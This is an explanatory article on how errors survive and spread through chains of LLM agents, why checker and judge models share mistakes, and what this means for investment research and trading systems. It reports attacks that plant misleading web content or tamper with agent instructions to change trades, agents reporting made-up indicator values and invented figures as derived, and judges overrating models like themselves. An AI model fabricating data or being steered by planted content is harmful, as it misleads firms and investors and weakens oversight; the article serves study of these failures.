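Singh and Pawar also tested four other models on the researcher's text, again without the source. Detection of the same errors ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, which suggests that model quality matters a good deal. They conclude instead that the limit is structural. They are right that a model can't rule out a plausible number by reasoning alone, and $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for Boeing. The models did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages, where a large shift often looks absurd. Singh and Pawar also estimate that the strongest model would detect only 60% to 65% of errors at the last stage, but they did not test this projection.

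### Checking at the handoffs and at the end

The Gemini run was part of a second experiment, which compared three versions of the chain on the same 346 errors. The first had no check. In the second, a program compared the finished report with reference values. The third used the program as a gate, a check that can stop or correct an output before the next model uses it. The program ran after each of the first three agents and attached corrections for the next agent.

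With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with the gates. The share of reports free of planted errors was 18.6% with no check, 20.0% with the end check and 68.6% with the gates.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. Their experiment can't support this, because the end check could only record what it found in a finished report, not correct it. The 2.3-point improvement must therefore be chance variation between runs. The gates ran earlier and could also pass on corrections, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and correction. A fairer comparison would have let the end check send the report back with the right figures marked.

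Such a check would have had many errors to correct. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text, so the earlier steps had not destroyed all the information needed to find them. The program could compare the text with the reference values at any stage because those values were kept outside the chain. A disadvantage of a late check, which this experiment didn't measure, is that after correcting the cost figure, someone must also recalculate the growth rate and withdraw the explanation about supply chains.

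The gates also left gaps in some reports. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure but failed to insert the right one. Singh and Pawar estimate that the gates lowered quality by 0.51 points on a five-point scale of internal consistency, compared with the end-check version. But the end-check version itself scored 0.28 points higher than the version with no check (4.44 against 4.16), although both produced their reports in the same way. If chance alone can produce a gap of that size, the gates' effect on quality is quite uncertain. The scale also gives no credit for correct figures.

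### The product formula again

The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar subtract each rate from 100% to get the probability of escaping that gate, and multiply the results:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

In the paper's own table, at least one gate caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice the prediction. The multiplication would be right if the later gates caught errors the first gate had missed as often as they caught other errors. But the first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two together caught only about five of those. All three gates were the same program, so if it failed to match a figure once, it was likely to fail again.

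Singh and Pawar compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived, and attribute the gap to rounding and differences in number format. But surviving is different from escaping the gates. The writer leaves out some errors that no gate catches, and other errors survive after a gate catches them because the next agent does not apply the correction.

The claim that embedding an error in narrative is "near-irreversible" rests on the 89.3% escape probability at the last gate. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, that figure appears to be a share of all 346 errors. But the earlier gates and the writer had already left only 24.6% of the planted figures in the text, or about 85. If the 37 errors caught by the last gate were among those 85, it caught more than 40% of the errors it could have caught. That is a poor rate, but it hardly shows that the rest were beyond recovery.

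Their advice to put the first gate as early as possible still holds despite these objections, because that gate alone caught almost as many errors as all three together. In the debt case, a single check between the extraction and the division would give the firm most of the benefit.

A real firm should expect a lower catch rate, though. The gates already had reference values, whereas the firm would first have to find the right line in the annual report. The planted errors were also easier to catch than some real ones. For example, an extraction model may copy last year's debt by mistake, and a program that only looks for matching numbers could approve it because that number does appear in the report. Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, which they think may be more common in practice in some fields.

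Both chains ran on small, old models. Newer models might more reliably follow the gates' corrections and notice implausible figures, but they would still need the filing, or an accurate memory of it, to know what Boeing spent.

### Why the other chain reduced its errors

These results seem to contradict those of Jamshidi and colleagues, who found that the hallucination score fell along the chain. Much of the difference comes from what the agents had access to. The agents in the Jamshidi study had the original prompt and could correct a false claim about photosynthesis from memory, while the reviewer in the other chain had neither the filing nor the researcher's notes.

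However, a model's memory can replace a source better on some topics than on others. In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment, average factual accuracy was 0.906 on photosynthesis but 0.589 on black holes. A single model that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.798 across the topics, compared with 0.769 for the last agent in the three-agent chain.

The studies also measured different things. Leaving out a false claim can improve Jamshidi and colleagues' hallucination score, but in Singh and Pawar's first experiment it could count as a failure to detect the error. Singh and Pawar's closest measure to the hallucination score is the share of planted figures still in the text. That share also fell along their chain, even without a check. But each question began with two or three planted errors, and more than 80% of the unchecked reports still contained at least one.

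## Why a second model may miss the first one's mistake

Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no filing to check the figures against. Suppose the investment firm does give its checking model the annual report. Reading the same reports, the extraction model and the checking model each get the debt figure wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of reports, and adding a third such model would reduce that to 0.1%. A few mediocre models in a row would then make a very safe system, and that prospect is much of the appeal of adding a checker.

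As with Singh and Pawar's gates, multiplying the two models' failure rates is right only if the checking model fails no more often on reports the extraction model got wrong than on other reports.

### The formula for joint misses

For each model, write 1 for every report it gets wrong and 0 for every report it gets right. If both models miss a share m of the reports, each column of ones and zeros has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The covariance of the two columns is the share of reports that both models miss, minus the m² expected from independent models. The correlation r is that covariance divided by the variance, so

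share that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m).

With m at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation r | Reports that both models miss | First model's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the models have different error rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

For larger groups, statisticians use the effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the correlation between any two models' errors. This is the number of independent models whose average error would vary as much as that of the n correlated ones. With r = 0.6, ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 1.7.

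Two models can also be wrong in different ways. If the extraction model returns $12 million and the checking model returns $210 million, both may be wrong, but the firm can see that they disagree. An error passes unnoticed when both models give the same wrong answer.

### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. On Helm, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with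 12.7% by chance.

This measure leaves out correct answers, so two models don't look alike merely because both are good. It differs from r, which reflects how often both models are wrong, and the firm needs to know both values. With m = 10%, r = 0.6 and 60% agreement on errors, the two models give the same wrong figure in 3.8% of reports and different wrong figures in another 2.6%.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because people who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and students who get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and so attract the more accurate models.

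Pairs of models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after these factors were accounted for. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly stated a connection between them.

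The researchers also used several strong models as judges, treating each one's answers as the answer key. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. For models weaker than the judge, wrongly accepted answers were more common than wrongly rejected ones, so the judge overrated these models, especially those from its own developer. It underrated models stronger than itself. A firm that uses a strong model to grade a weaker, cheaper one will therefore probably underestimate the cheaper model's error rate.

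*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports similar conclusions, using a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

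### Tests from 2026

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's. The newest evidence suggests that models have become less varied as they have grown stronger. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked LLM judges to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

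The three strong judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This ratio overstates the problem, because it rises as errors become rarer, even if r stays the same. The strong judges' errors are more alike than the open-weight judges', but they fail together much less often. By the formula, two judges with an 8% error rate and r = 0.56 are both wrong on 4.8% of pairs, while two of the open-weight judges, with a 34% error rate and r = 0.20, are both wrong on 16%.

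A firm could also combine a strong judge with a weak one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. With the error rates above, a strong and a weak judge would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs, slightly fewer than two strong judges would. But the weak judge would also wrongly flag a third of the strong judge's right answers, whereas a second strong judge would flag 3% or 4%.

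Correlated errors limit how much a larger panel of models helps. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

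A panel can still be useful when it is worth few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a labelling system for online shops, estimates that its 21 judge configurations are worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members.

### A different design and the same errors

Models that work differently might be expected to make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These return only a probability for each permitted answer, whereas ordinary LLM judges reason before they answer. Both kinds marked the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, and the researchers compared the results with human raters' marks.

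The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%. Some repetition would occur anyway. For example, most of the judges tend to mark more strictly than people do. To estimate how much, the researchers counted how often each LLM gave the same wrong mark to other items with the same criterion and the same human mark. From those counts, they expected a repetition rate of 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's.

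Shared errors limit a common way to save money, which is to run a cheap model on every case and an expensive one only on the uncertain cases. The cheap model's confident errors never reach the expensive model, which in this experiment would have repeated most of them. When Jev judged every case first and the uncertain ones went to fast, lower-priced LLMs, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable cut-off for uncertainty.

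### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher correlations, although the models are older. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

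These correlations are not comparable with the r in the formula, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If two people each picked a random forecast between 25% and 75%, on questions of which half turned out to be "yes", their errors would have a correlation of about 0.92, although their guesses were unrelated. Spiro's result does imply that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of their error. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias than the correlations.

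Some of the questions closed as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Excluding them raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts did move towards the models' forecasts, but this was no longer significant after Spiro allowed for their movement towards the true outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models, so they have less reason than most users to copy them.

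### What could cause the correlation

Two models may make the same apparent mistake because they learned from the same data or went through similar training afterwards. The questions may also be ambiguous or hard, or the models may be right and the reference labels wrong. A checker with a different training history could help if the cause is shared data or similar training, but a firm with ambiguous questions or wrong labels needs to fix those instead.

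Developers disclose too little for anyone to test the effect of shared data directly, but there is some indirect evidence. Spiro found that the models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed (r = 0.87), as one would expect if models had learned people's errors from their writing. However, five topics are very few, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The link is more concrete for the Decider. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, its released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some training examples, and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors, belongs to the same family as Sol.

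Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of later training by fine-tuning three small models on preferences between responses. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But this training lasted 100 steps and used about 200 pairs of responses, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the much longer training that commercial models receive.

Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the correlation. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other connection between the judges' errors, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. In Hossain and colleagues' data, adjusting for how hard each pair was for the open-weight judges barely changed the correlation between frontier judges. Both tests measure difficulty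 using responses from people or weaker models, so they could fail to account for questions that are hard mainly for strong models.

Ambiguity may explain some of the shared errors. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so some of those "errors" may be reasonable opinions that the models happen to share. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which would make every judge that relied on the criteria wrong in the same direction. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

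Wrong labels may matter more than Hossain and colleagues suggest. When they reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on the open-weight judges, which are wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few false errors make little difference. False errors could raise the correlation much more for judges with an 8% error rate. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, two such judges answer all of those pairs correctly, and their real errors are independent. The benchmark would count both judges as wrong on the same 4% of pairs, and the measured correlation would be about 0.48.

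The researchers used the second version of the benchmark RewardBench, which Kohli deliberately avoided because LLMs had supplied the reference labels for several of its categories. There is no evidence that 4% of these labels are wrong, but that possibility is a reason to be cautious about the figure of 0.56.

### What a correlated checker can still do

Even with r = 0.6, the checking model is useful. In 1,000 reports, the extraction model makes 100 errors. If the two models give the same wrong figure in 60% of the reports they both get wrong, the checker returns a different figure in about 62 of those 100 cases. It also disagrees in 36 reports where the extraction model was right. An analyst who looked up the debt in all 98 reports where the models disagree would find 62 errors, and 38 would remain.

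A second model can also be stronger where the first is weak. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check long research reports and records of coding work against specific requirements, and gave met and unmet requirements equal weight when scoring the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the research reports, scoring 94.7% to GPT-5.4's 91.4%, but GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, scoring 89.4% to Gemini's 86.5%. These scores suggest that the better checker depends on the work, though they don't measure how many errors the two models share.

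*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is fairly thin, because Song had to exclude one run of uncertain origin and could not verify the rest of Claude's records.

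Planted errors may also make a checker look better than it is. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors but miss those a particular model tends to make, so a fair test has to use that model's own errors. If the checker always accepts 5% of the extraction model's errors, at least that share will survive however many times the check is repeated.

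In most of these studies, the models answered the same question from the same material. A checker with new evidence or a different task may be much more independent than the correlations measured in those studies suggest. In the debt case, a model could compare the extracted $12 million with the previous year's report and flag the apparent 90% drop. A confusing table in this year's report would not affect that comparison, even if the same model did both the extraction and the check.

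Merely taking context away from the checker seems to help less. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed its work about as well in the original conversation as in a new session where it saw only the finished work. Withholding the original requirements raised the two Gemini reviewers' scores by 2 to 3 points but did not improve GPT-5.4's.

The measured correlation can also make a checker look more independent than it is. A model might get the debt right when it answers separately, yet accept the wrong figure when asked to check it. In Huang and colleagues' example, the reviewing agent approved faulty code because a comment said that a bug had been fixed.

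### Many users of the same model

Correlation also matters between users who never check one another's work. Suppose 1,000 firms each ask a model about the same company, and each has a 10% chance of a wrong answer. On average, 100 firms get a wrong answer, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation of that number is

√(N·m(1 − m)·[1 + (N − 1)r]),

where N is the number of firms. It is about 9 firms if their errors are independent and about 232 if r = 0.6. In the first case, the number of misled firms stays close to 100. In the second, most companies mislead few firms and an occasional one misleads several hundred at once. If those firms then trade on the same mistake, they can also move the price together.

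Concentration also matters to someone who needs just one favourable decision. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used one model and got identical rankings, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so excluding them was not necessarily a mistake.

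In the simulation, more variety among models did not always lead to better decisions. When each firm could hire one person, firms made the worst hires if they all used the same model. They made the best hires with the latest models from five developers, apparently because those models were more accurate, even though they were more alike than a random selection.

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an earlier study that found the same pattern in nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, sold between 2020 and 2022. On all 11 datasets, the systems succeeded together or failed together more often than their separate accuracies would predict. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly. People whom every system misclassified therefore gained little, and had no better product to switch to.

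## Investment research and recommendations

The three models in the debt case handle only some of the steps between an annual report and a purchase of shares. A fuller chain would also summarise the report's text, estimate what the shares are worth, check the proposed trade against the client's risk limits and place the order. TradingAgents, a research system that imitates a trading firm, divides this work among twelve agents. *POIROT* (2026) describes four analysts who cover market prices, company accounts, news and social media. A research team then weighs the optimistic and pessimistic cases, three more agents discuss risk, and a risk manager and a trader make the final decision.

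*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) describes a common pattern in such systems. Analyst agents turn data into text, and coordinators combine the texts into a position and criticise it. In some systems, a controller then applies risk limits and an executor places the order. The agents that commit the money can therefore be several handoffs away from the original data.

### What firms use and who approves it

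Banks seem to use much less of this chain than researchers have built. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) report in *BankerToolBench* that banks typically use AI for separate tasks, such as drafting text, summarising filings and retrieving data. Many bankers give AI parts of a job and keep a person in charge of the whole. In trading, the chain may be closer to complete. Na and Wang (2026) write in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that multi-agent systems are moving from prototypes to live deployments that control real assets.

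Private investors can consult AI tools directly instead of going through a firm. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites research showing that these investors ask AI tools about companies on a large scale, and that overall trading activity is associated with the tools' recommendations. The association could arise partly because the tools and the investors respond to the same news.

For work that isn't automated, Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, recommends that a second team member review the data, the instructions and the answer before anyone uses AI output formally. For automated chains, Shen suggests "control agents" that score the final response and send it to a human supervisor if the score passes a threshold, so the supervisor sees only the responses that a model has flagged. These are one practitioner's proposals, and actual practice may be stricter or looser.

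### A correct analysis of the wrong company

Shen also gives a hypothetical example of an error near the start of a chain. A client wants to trade Apple (AAPL), but a parsing agent makes a mistake, and a database agent then fetches the history of APLE, the ticker for the hotel owner Apple Hospitality REIT. The example ends there, but an analytics agent could then calculate the risk of the hotel shares correctly, and a writing agent could describe that risk accurately under the heading "Apple".

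Firms want a parser because clients write informally. Shen shows two requests for the same option on Apple, Amazon and Microsoft shares, with the terms in a different order and the date in a different format. The parser turns either request into labelled fields that pricing software can read. A format check on the ticker field would accept both APLE and AAPL, since both are real tickers. Only the client's message shows which company the client meant, but the database agent can fetch a price history without it, so a designer might well leave it out of the agent's input.

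In another of Shen's hypothetical cases, a client asks for a trading strategy weighted by "VOL", meaning volatility, but the chain calculates average trading volume instead. This mistake should be easier to notice, because volume is a count of shares and volatility is usually a percentage. But if the next agent converts the numbers into portfolio weights that add up to 100%, the units disappear, and weights based on volume look much like weights based on volatility.

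*POIROT* planted faults in TradingAgents to see whether models could trace them, and found other faults of this kind in the same sessions that nobody had planted. The feed of company accounts included quarters after the simulated date of the analysis. Two of the analysts also reported values for market indicators without calling the tools that retrieve the data.

The faulty feed could make the system look better than it is, because a trading system given next quarter's earnings will probably do well in a test on past data and then lose the advantage in live trading. An indicator value that the analyst made up has the same form as one it looked up, so a downstream agent can't tell them apart without the record of tool calls.

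Attackers can use the same routes. Na and Wang study two kinds of attack. One plants misleading content on web pages that the agents read, and the other tampers with an agent's instructions. They match an attack to each of four roles (analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager) and test whether the false signal changes the final trade. This is a stricter test than checking whether the signal survives in the agents' text, since a risk manager might repeat a false claim and still block the trade. They also use market data from after the models' training cut-off, so the models could not remember the prices.

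*Contagion on the Trading Floor* focuses on attacks through ordinary inputs such as news and social media. An attacker can use this route without access to the firm, and a journalist's honest mistake can enter the same way. But because an attacker can choose the claim most likely to move the trade, the success rates of attacks would be a poor estimate of how often accidental errors get through. Both papers appeared in the second half of 2026 and describe themselves as the first systematic study of their question.

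### How valuation magnifies small errors

Once a figure has entered the chain, the valuation step can enlarge the error in it. A standard formula for the value of a share that pays a steadily growing dividend is

value = D/(r − g),

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the yearly growth of the dividend. With a dividend of $1, r = 8% and g = 3%, the share is worth 1/0.05, or $20. If an extraction model reads the growth rate as 4%, the valuation model gets 1/0.04, or $25, which is 25% too high.

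The size of the error depends on how close growth is to the required return. The table keeps the dividend at $1 and r at 8%, and overstates growth by one percentage point each time.

| True growth | Correct value | Value with growth one point too high | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14.29 | $16.67 | 17% |
| 3% | $20.00 | $25.00 | 25% |
| 5% | $33.33 | $50.00 | 50% |
| 6% | $50.00 | $100.00 | 100% |

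Whether this counts as magnification depends on how you measure the original error. Raising the growth rate from 3% to 4% increases it by a third, but increases the value by only 25%. For small errors, a 1% relative change in the growth rate g changes the value by about g/(r − g) percent, where r is the required return, so the formula enlarges relative errors only when g is more than half of r. The bigger practical problem is that the error is hard to spot, because 4% looks as plausible as 3%.

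The next step, the recommendation, can hide the error or be reversed by it, depending on the share price. If the shares trade at $30, both values are below the price and the firm recommends against buying either way. At $22, the correct value is below the price and the wrong one is above it, so the misread growth rate leads the firm to recommend buying when it should recommend against it. When a recommendation has only two or three possible answers, many errors don't change it, but a few reverse it.

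Debt has a similar effect. Suppose the firm in the debt case values the manufacturer's whole business at five times its yearly earnings of $60 million, or $300 million. The shareholders' part is what remains after subtracting net debt. It is $180 million with the true debt of $120 million, but $288 million with the extracted figure of $12 million. The shares then look 60% more valuable than they are, even though the model valued the business correctly.

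### A risk that the model can find but hardly uses

In all these examples, an incorrect figure enters the chain, but a correct fact can also disappear from it. Liu and Liu tested this with the annual reports of twelve US companies. For each company, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They put this paragraph into a short version of the report and asked a model for an investment judgment, then asked again with each of five neutral paragraphs in its place. They measured the disclosure's influence as the difference between the judgment with it and the average judgment without it.

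The researchers then added accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company, lengthening the text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. In separate calls, they asked the model what the report said about the risk. Their main model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and they also tested Qwen3.8-Max, a commercial model. The influence figures in the table are in percentage points. They show the change in Qwen3.5's probability of recommending a sale, and the change in Qwen3.8-Max's stated probability that the company would default within a year.

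| Length in tokens | Influence on Qwen3.5 9B | Companies for which it retrieved the risk | Influence on Qwen3.8-Max | Share of facts it retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 12 of 12 | 6.1 | 77% |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 12 of 12 | 3.8 | 76% |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 12 of 12 | 4.6 | 72% |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 12 of 12 | 3.2 | 74% |

At 32,000 tokens, the disclosure influenced the smaller model's recommendation no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, although the model could still state the risk correctly when asked. A user who tests such a system by asking about the report would get good answers and might wrongly conclude that its recommendation takes the risk into account.

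The evidence for stronger models is less clear. Qwen3.8-Max's fall from 6.1 to 3.2 points could be due to chance (p = 0.199), and the main model is a base version without the later training that prepares a model for users. In the largest open-weight model in the study, with 27 billion parameters, the influence fell from 10.5 points but was still 3.4 at full length. The preliminary draft is good reason to test a system's recommendations directly, but it doesn't establish that today's best models ignore risks in long reports.

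A test of severity shows more clearly what the small model loses. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to nearly ruinous. In the short text, the model's average probability of recommending a sale differed by 23 percentage points between the mildest and the worst version. In the long text, the difference was only 4 points, but when the researchers compared versions in pairs, the model still ranked 79% of the pairs correctly, down from 93%. An investor would hear that one risk is worse than another but would get almost the same advice about both. Qwen3.8-Max did much better, keeping 88% of its short-text difference in the long text.

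They also removed real disclosures from twenty actual filings. Removing a disclosure from a short excerpt changed the 27-billion-parameter model's judgment by 3.7 points on average, though the confidence interval narrowly included zero. Removing it from the complete filing changed the judgment by 0.0 points, even though the model had correctly retrieved the disclosure in all twenty. This test is more realistic than the main experiment but harder to interpret, because the other information in a real filing could reasonably reduce the weight of any one risk.

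### What a summary leaves out

Long filings are a common reason for splitting the work into a chain. In one of Liu and Liu's arrangements, the model read the filing in pieces, took notes on each, and made its decision from the notes alone. The disclosure had practically no influence on the decision at any filing length, even at 2,000 tokens, where the whole text fitted into a single piece.

This happened because the notes usually left out the disclosure. It was missing in all 24 cases at 2,000 tokens and in 21 of 24 at 128,000 tokens. The model had copied facts from the beginning of each piece, such as revenue and cash, until it ran out of space, and many of the notes broke off mid-sentence. A larger allowance for notes or better instructions might have preserved the disclosure, so the result may not hold for every system that works from summaries.

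An omission like this would also pass a number-matching check like Singh and Pawar's, because every figure in the notes could be right. To find the omission, a checker needs either a list of what the notes should contain, or both the filing and a reason to look for that risk.

In another arrangement, the model first answered a specific question about the risk, and the researchers placed its answer just before the request for a decision, with the whole filing still available. This raised the influence at 128,000 tokens from 0.4 to 8.5 points. In a closer comparison, an answer the researchers wrote worked about as well as the model's own. Repeating the original paragraph word for word in the same place raised the influence to only 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

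Asking about one risk just before the decision may, however, give that risk too much weight. The 8.5-point effect is well above the 3.2-point effect of the same disclosure in the short text, and the study has no independent standard for how much a settlement should change an investor's mind. The method also requires someone to know which risk to ask about, which is easy when researchers have planted the disclosure but harder for an analyst reading a new filing.

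Liu and Liu tried Qwen3.8-Max's extended reasoning at three levels of effort, and none restored the influence in the long text. In the short text, reasoning reduced it from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9. Their explanation is that the fact weakens between where the model reads it and where it decides. To test this, they let the smaller model read a filing with the disclosure but replaced its internal running summary with one from the neutral version. About two-thirds of the influence disappeared, although the model could still look up the disclosure in the text.

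### Spreadsheets that the next user cannot correct

Investment research also reaches other people as files, which they edit and reuse. Lau and colleagues built their benchmark with 502 current and former investment bankers. It has 100 tasks that junior bankers do, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. Each task took a banker five hours on average. The agents received source documents and access to company filings and market data, and had to produce finished spreadsheets, slides and reports. An AI grader marked each result against about 150 criteria that bankers had written, and agreed with human graders 88.2% of the time.

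GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models but still failed nearly half of the criteria. Its work was acceptable, needing light edits at most, on 16% of the tasks, and on 13% when all three of its attempts had to be acceptable. In a separate assessment, bankers rated none of the models' outputs as ready to send, but more than half would still use them as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. That is a sensible way to use a draft, but any error a banker misses becomes part of the next version.

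The flaw most relevant to later users was in the promising-looking spreadsheets from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where most of the key values were typed in as fixed numbers instead of the formulas a banker would expect. In the dividend example, suppose the spreadsheet shows growth of 4% and a value of $25, and a colleague corrects the growth rate to 3%. A formula in the value cell would change the value to $20, but a typed-in 25 would stay the same, leaving the file with a correct assumption and a wrong result.

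A second model may be unable to detect this problem. Lau and colleagues note that some grading systems convert a spreadsheet to plain text before grading it, which replaces every formula with its current value. A typed 25 and a calculated 25 then look identical. Their own grader could open the file and inspect the formulas, and a checking model in a real chain would need the same access.

Other mistakes would spread in more familiar ways. In one merger model, an agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue. In a presentation, the same company's revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. Lau and colleagues also sorted the failures in GPT-5.4's work by type, and in 13% of them the agent had replaced missing data with invented figures and presented these as properly derived. A later reader could notice that the slides conflict, but no such conflict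 would reveal an invented offer price used consistently throughout the file.

These models are no longer the strongest. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 73.2%, on a different set of banking tasks in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* (2026). In Mercor's version for agents, *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, Gemini 3.7 Flash came first, passing 71.3% of tasks at the first attempt. Mercor publishes these benchmarks itself, and the scores aren't comparable with GPT-5.4's 16%. Lau and colleagues, who have a competing benchmark to promote, say that the tasks in the agent version took people only 1.36 hours on average and that 17% of them required a file. Newer models would probably do better on the longer tasks too, but a 71% pass rate would still leave many errors for the next user to find.

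### Many firms, similar models

So far, each error has stayed within one firm's chain, and that firm could in principle find and correct it. When many firms make the same mistaken trade because they use similar models, no single firm's records would show the whole problem.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on LLM agents in markets, describes how agents built on the same few models may reach similar conclusions and set similar limits on their losses. If the price fell to those limits, they would all sell at once and push it down further. The survey calls such risks "mechanistically plausible", based on argument rather than measurement.

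Some studies have found that LLMs make similar forecasts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites one in which eight LLMs' share price predictions tended to move together, and another in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The paper also feeds recorded LLM decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. None of the academic trading systems it rates has the controls that market rules require.

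The paper also identifies a link between the two kinds of error. If one firm's agent buys on a false signal, the price rises a little, and agents at other firms treat the new price as information. The price then works like a handoff between unconnected firms, so an error inside one chain can influence models that never received that chain's output.

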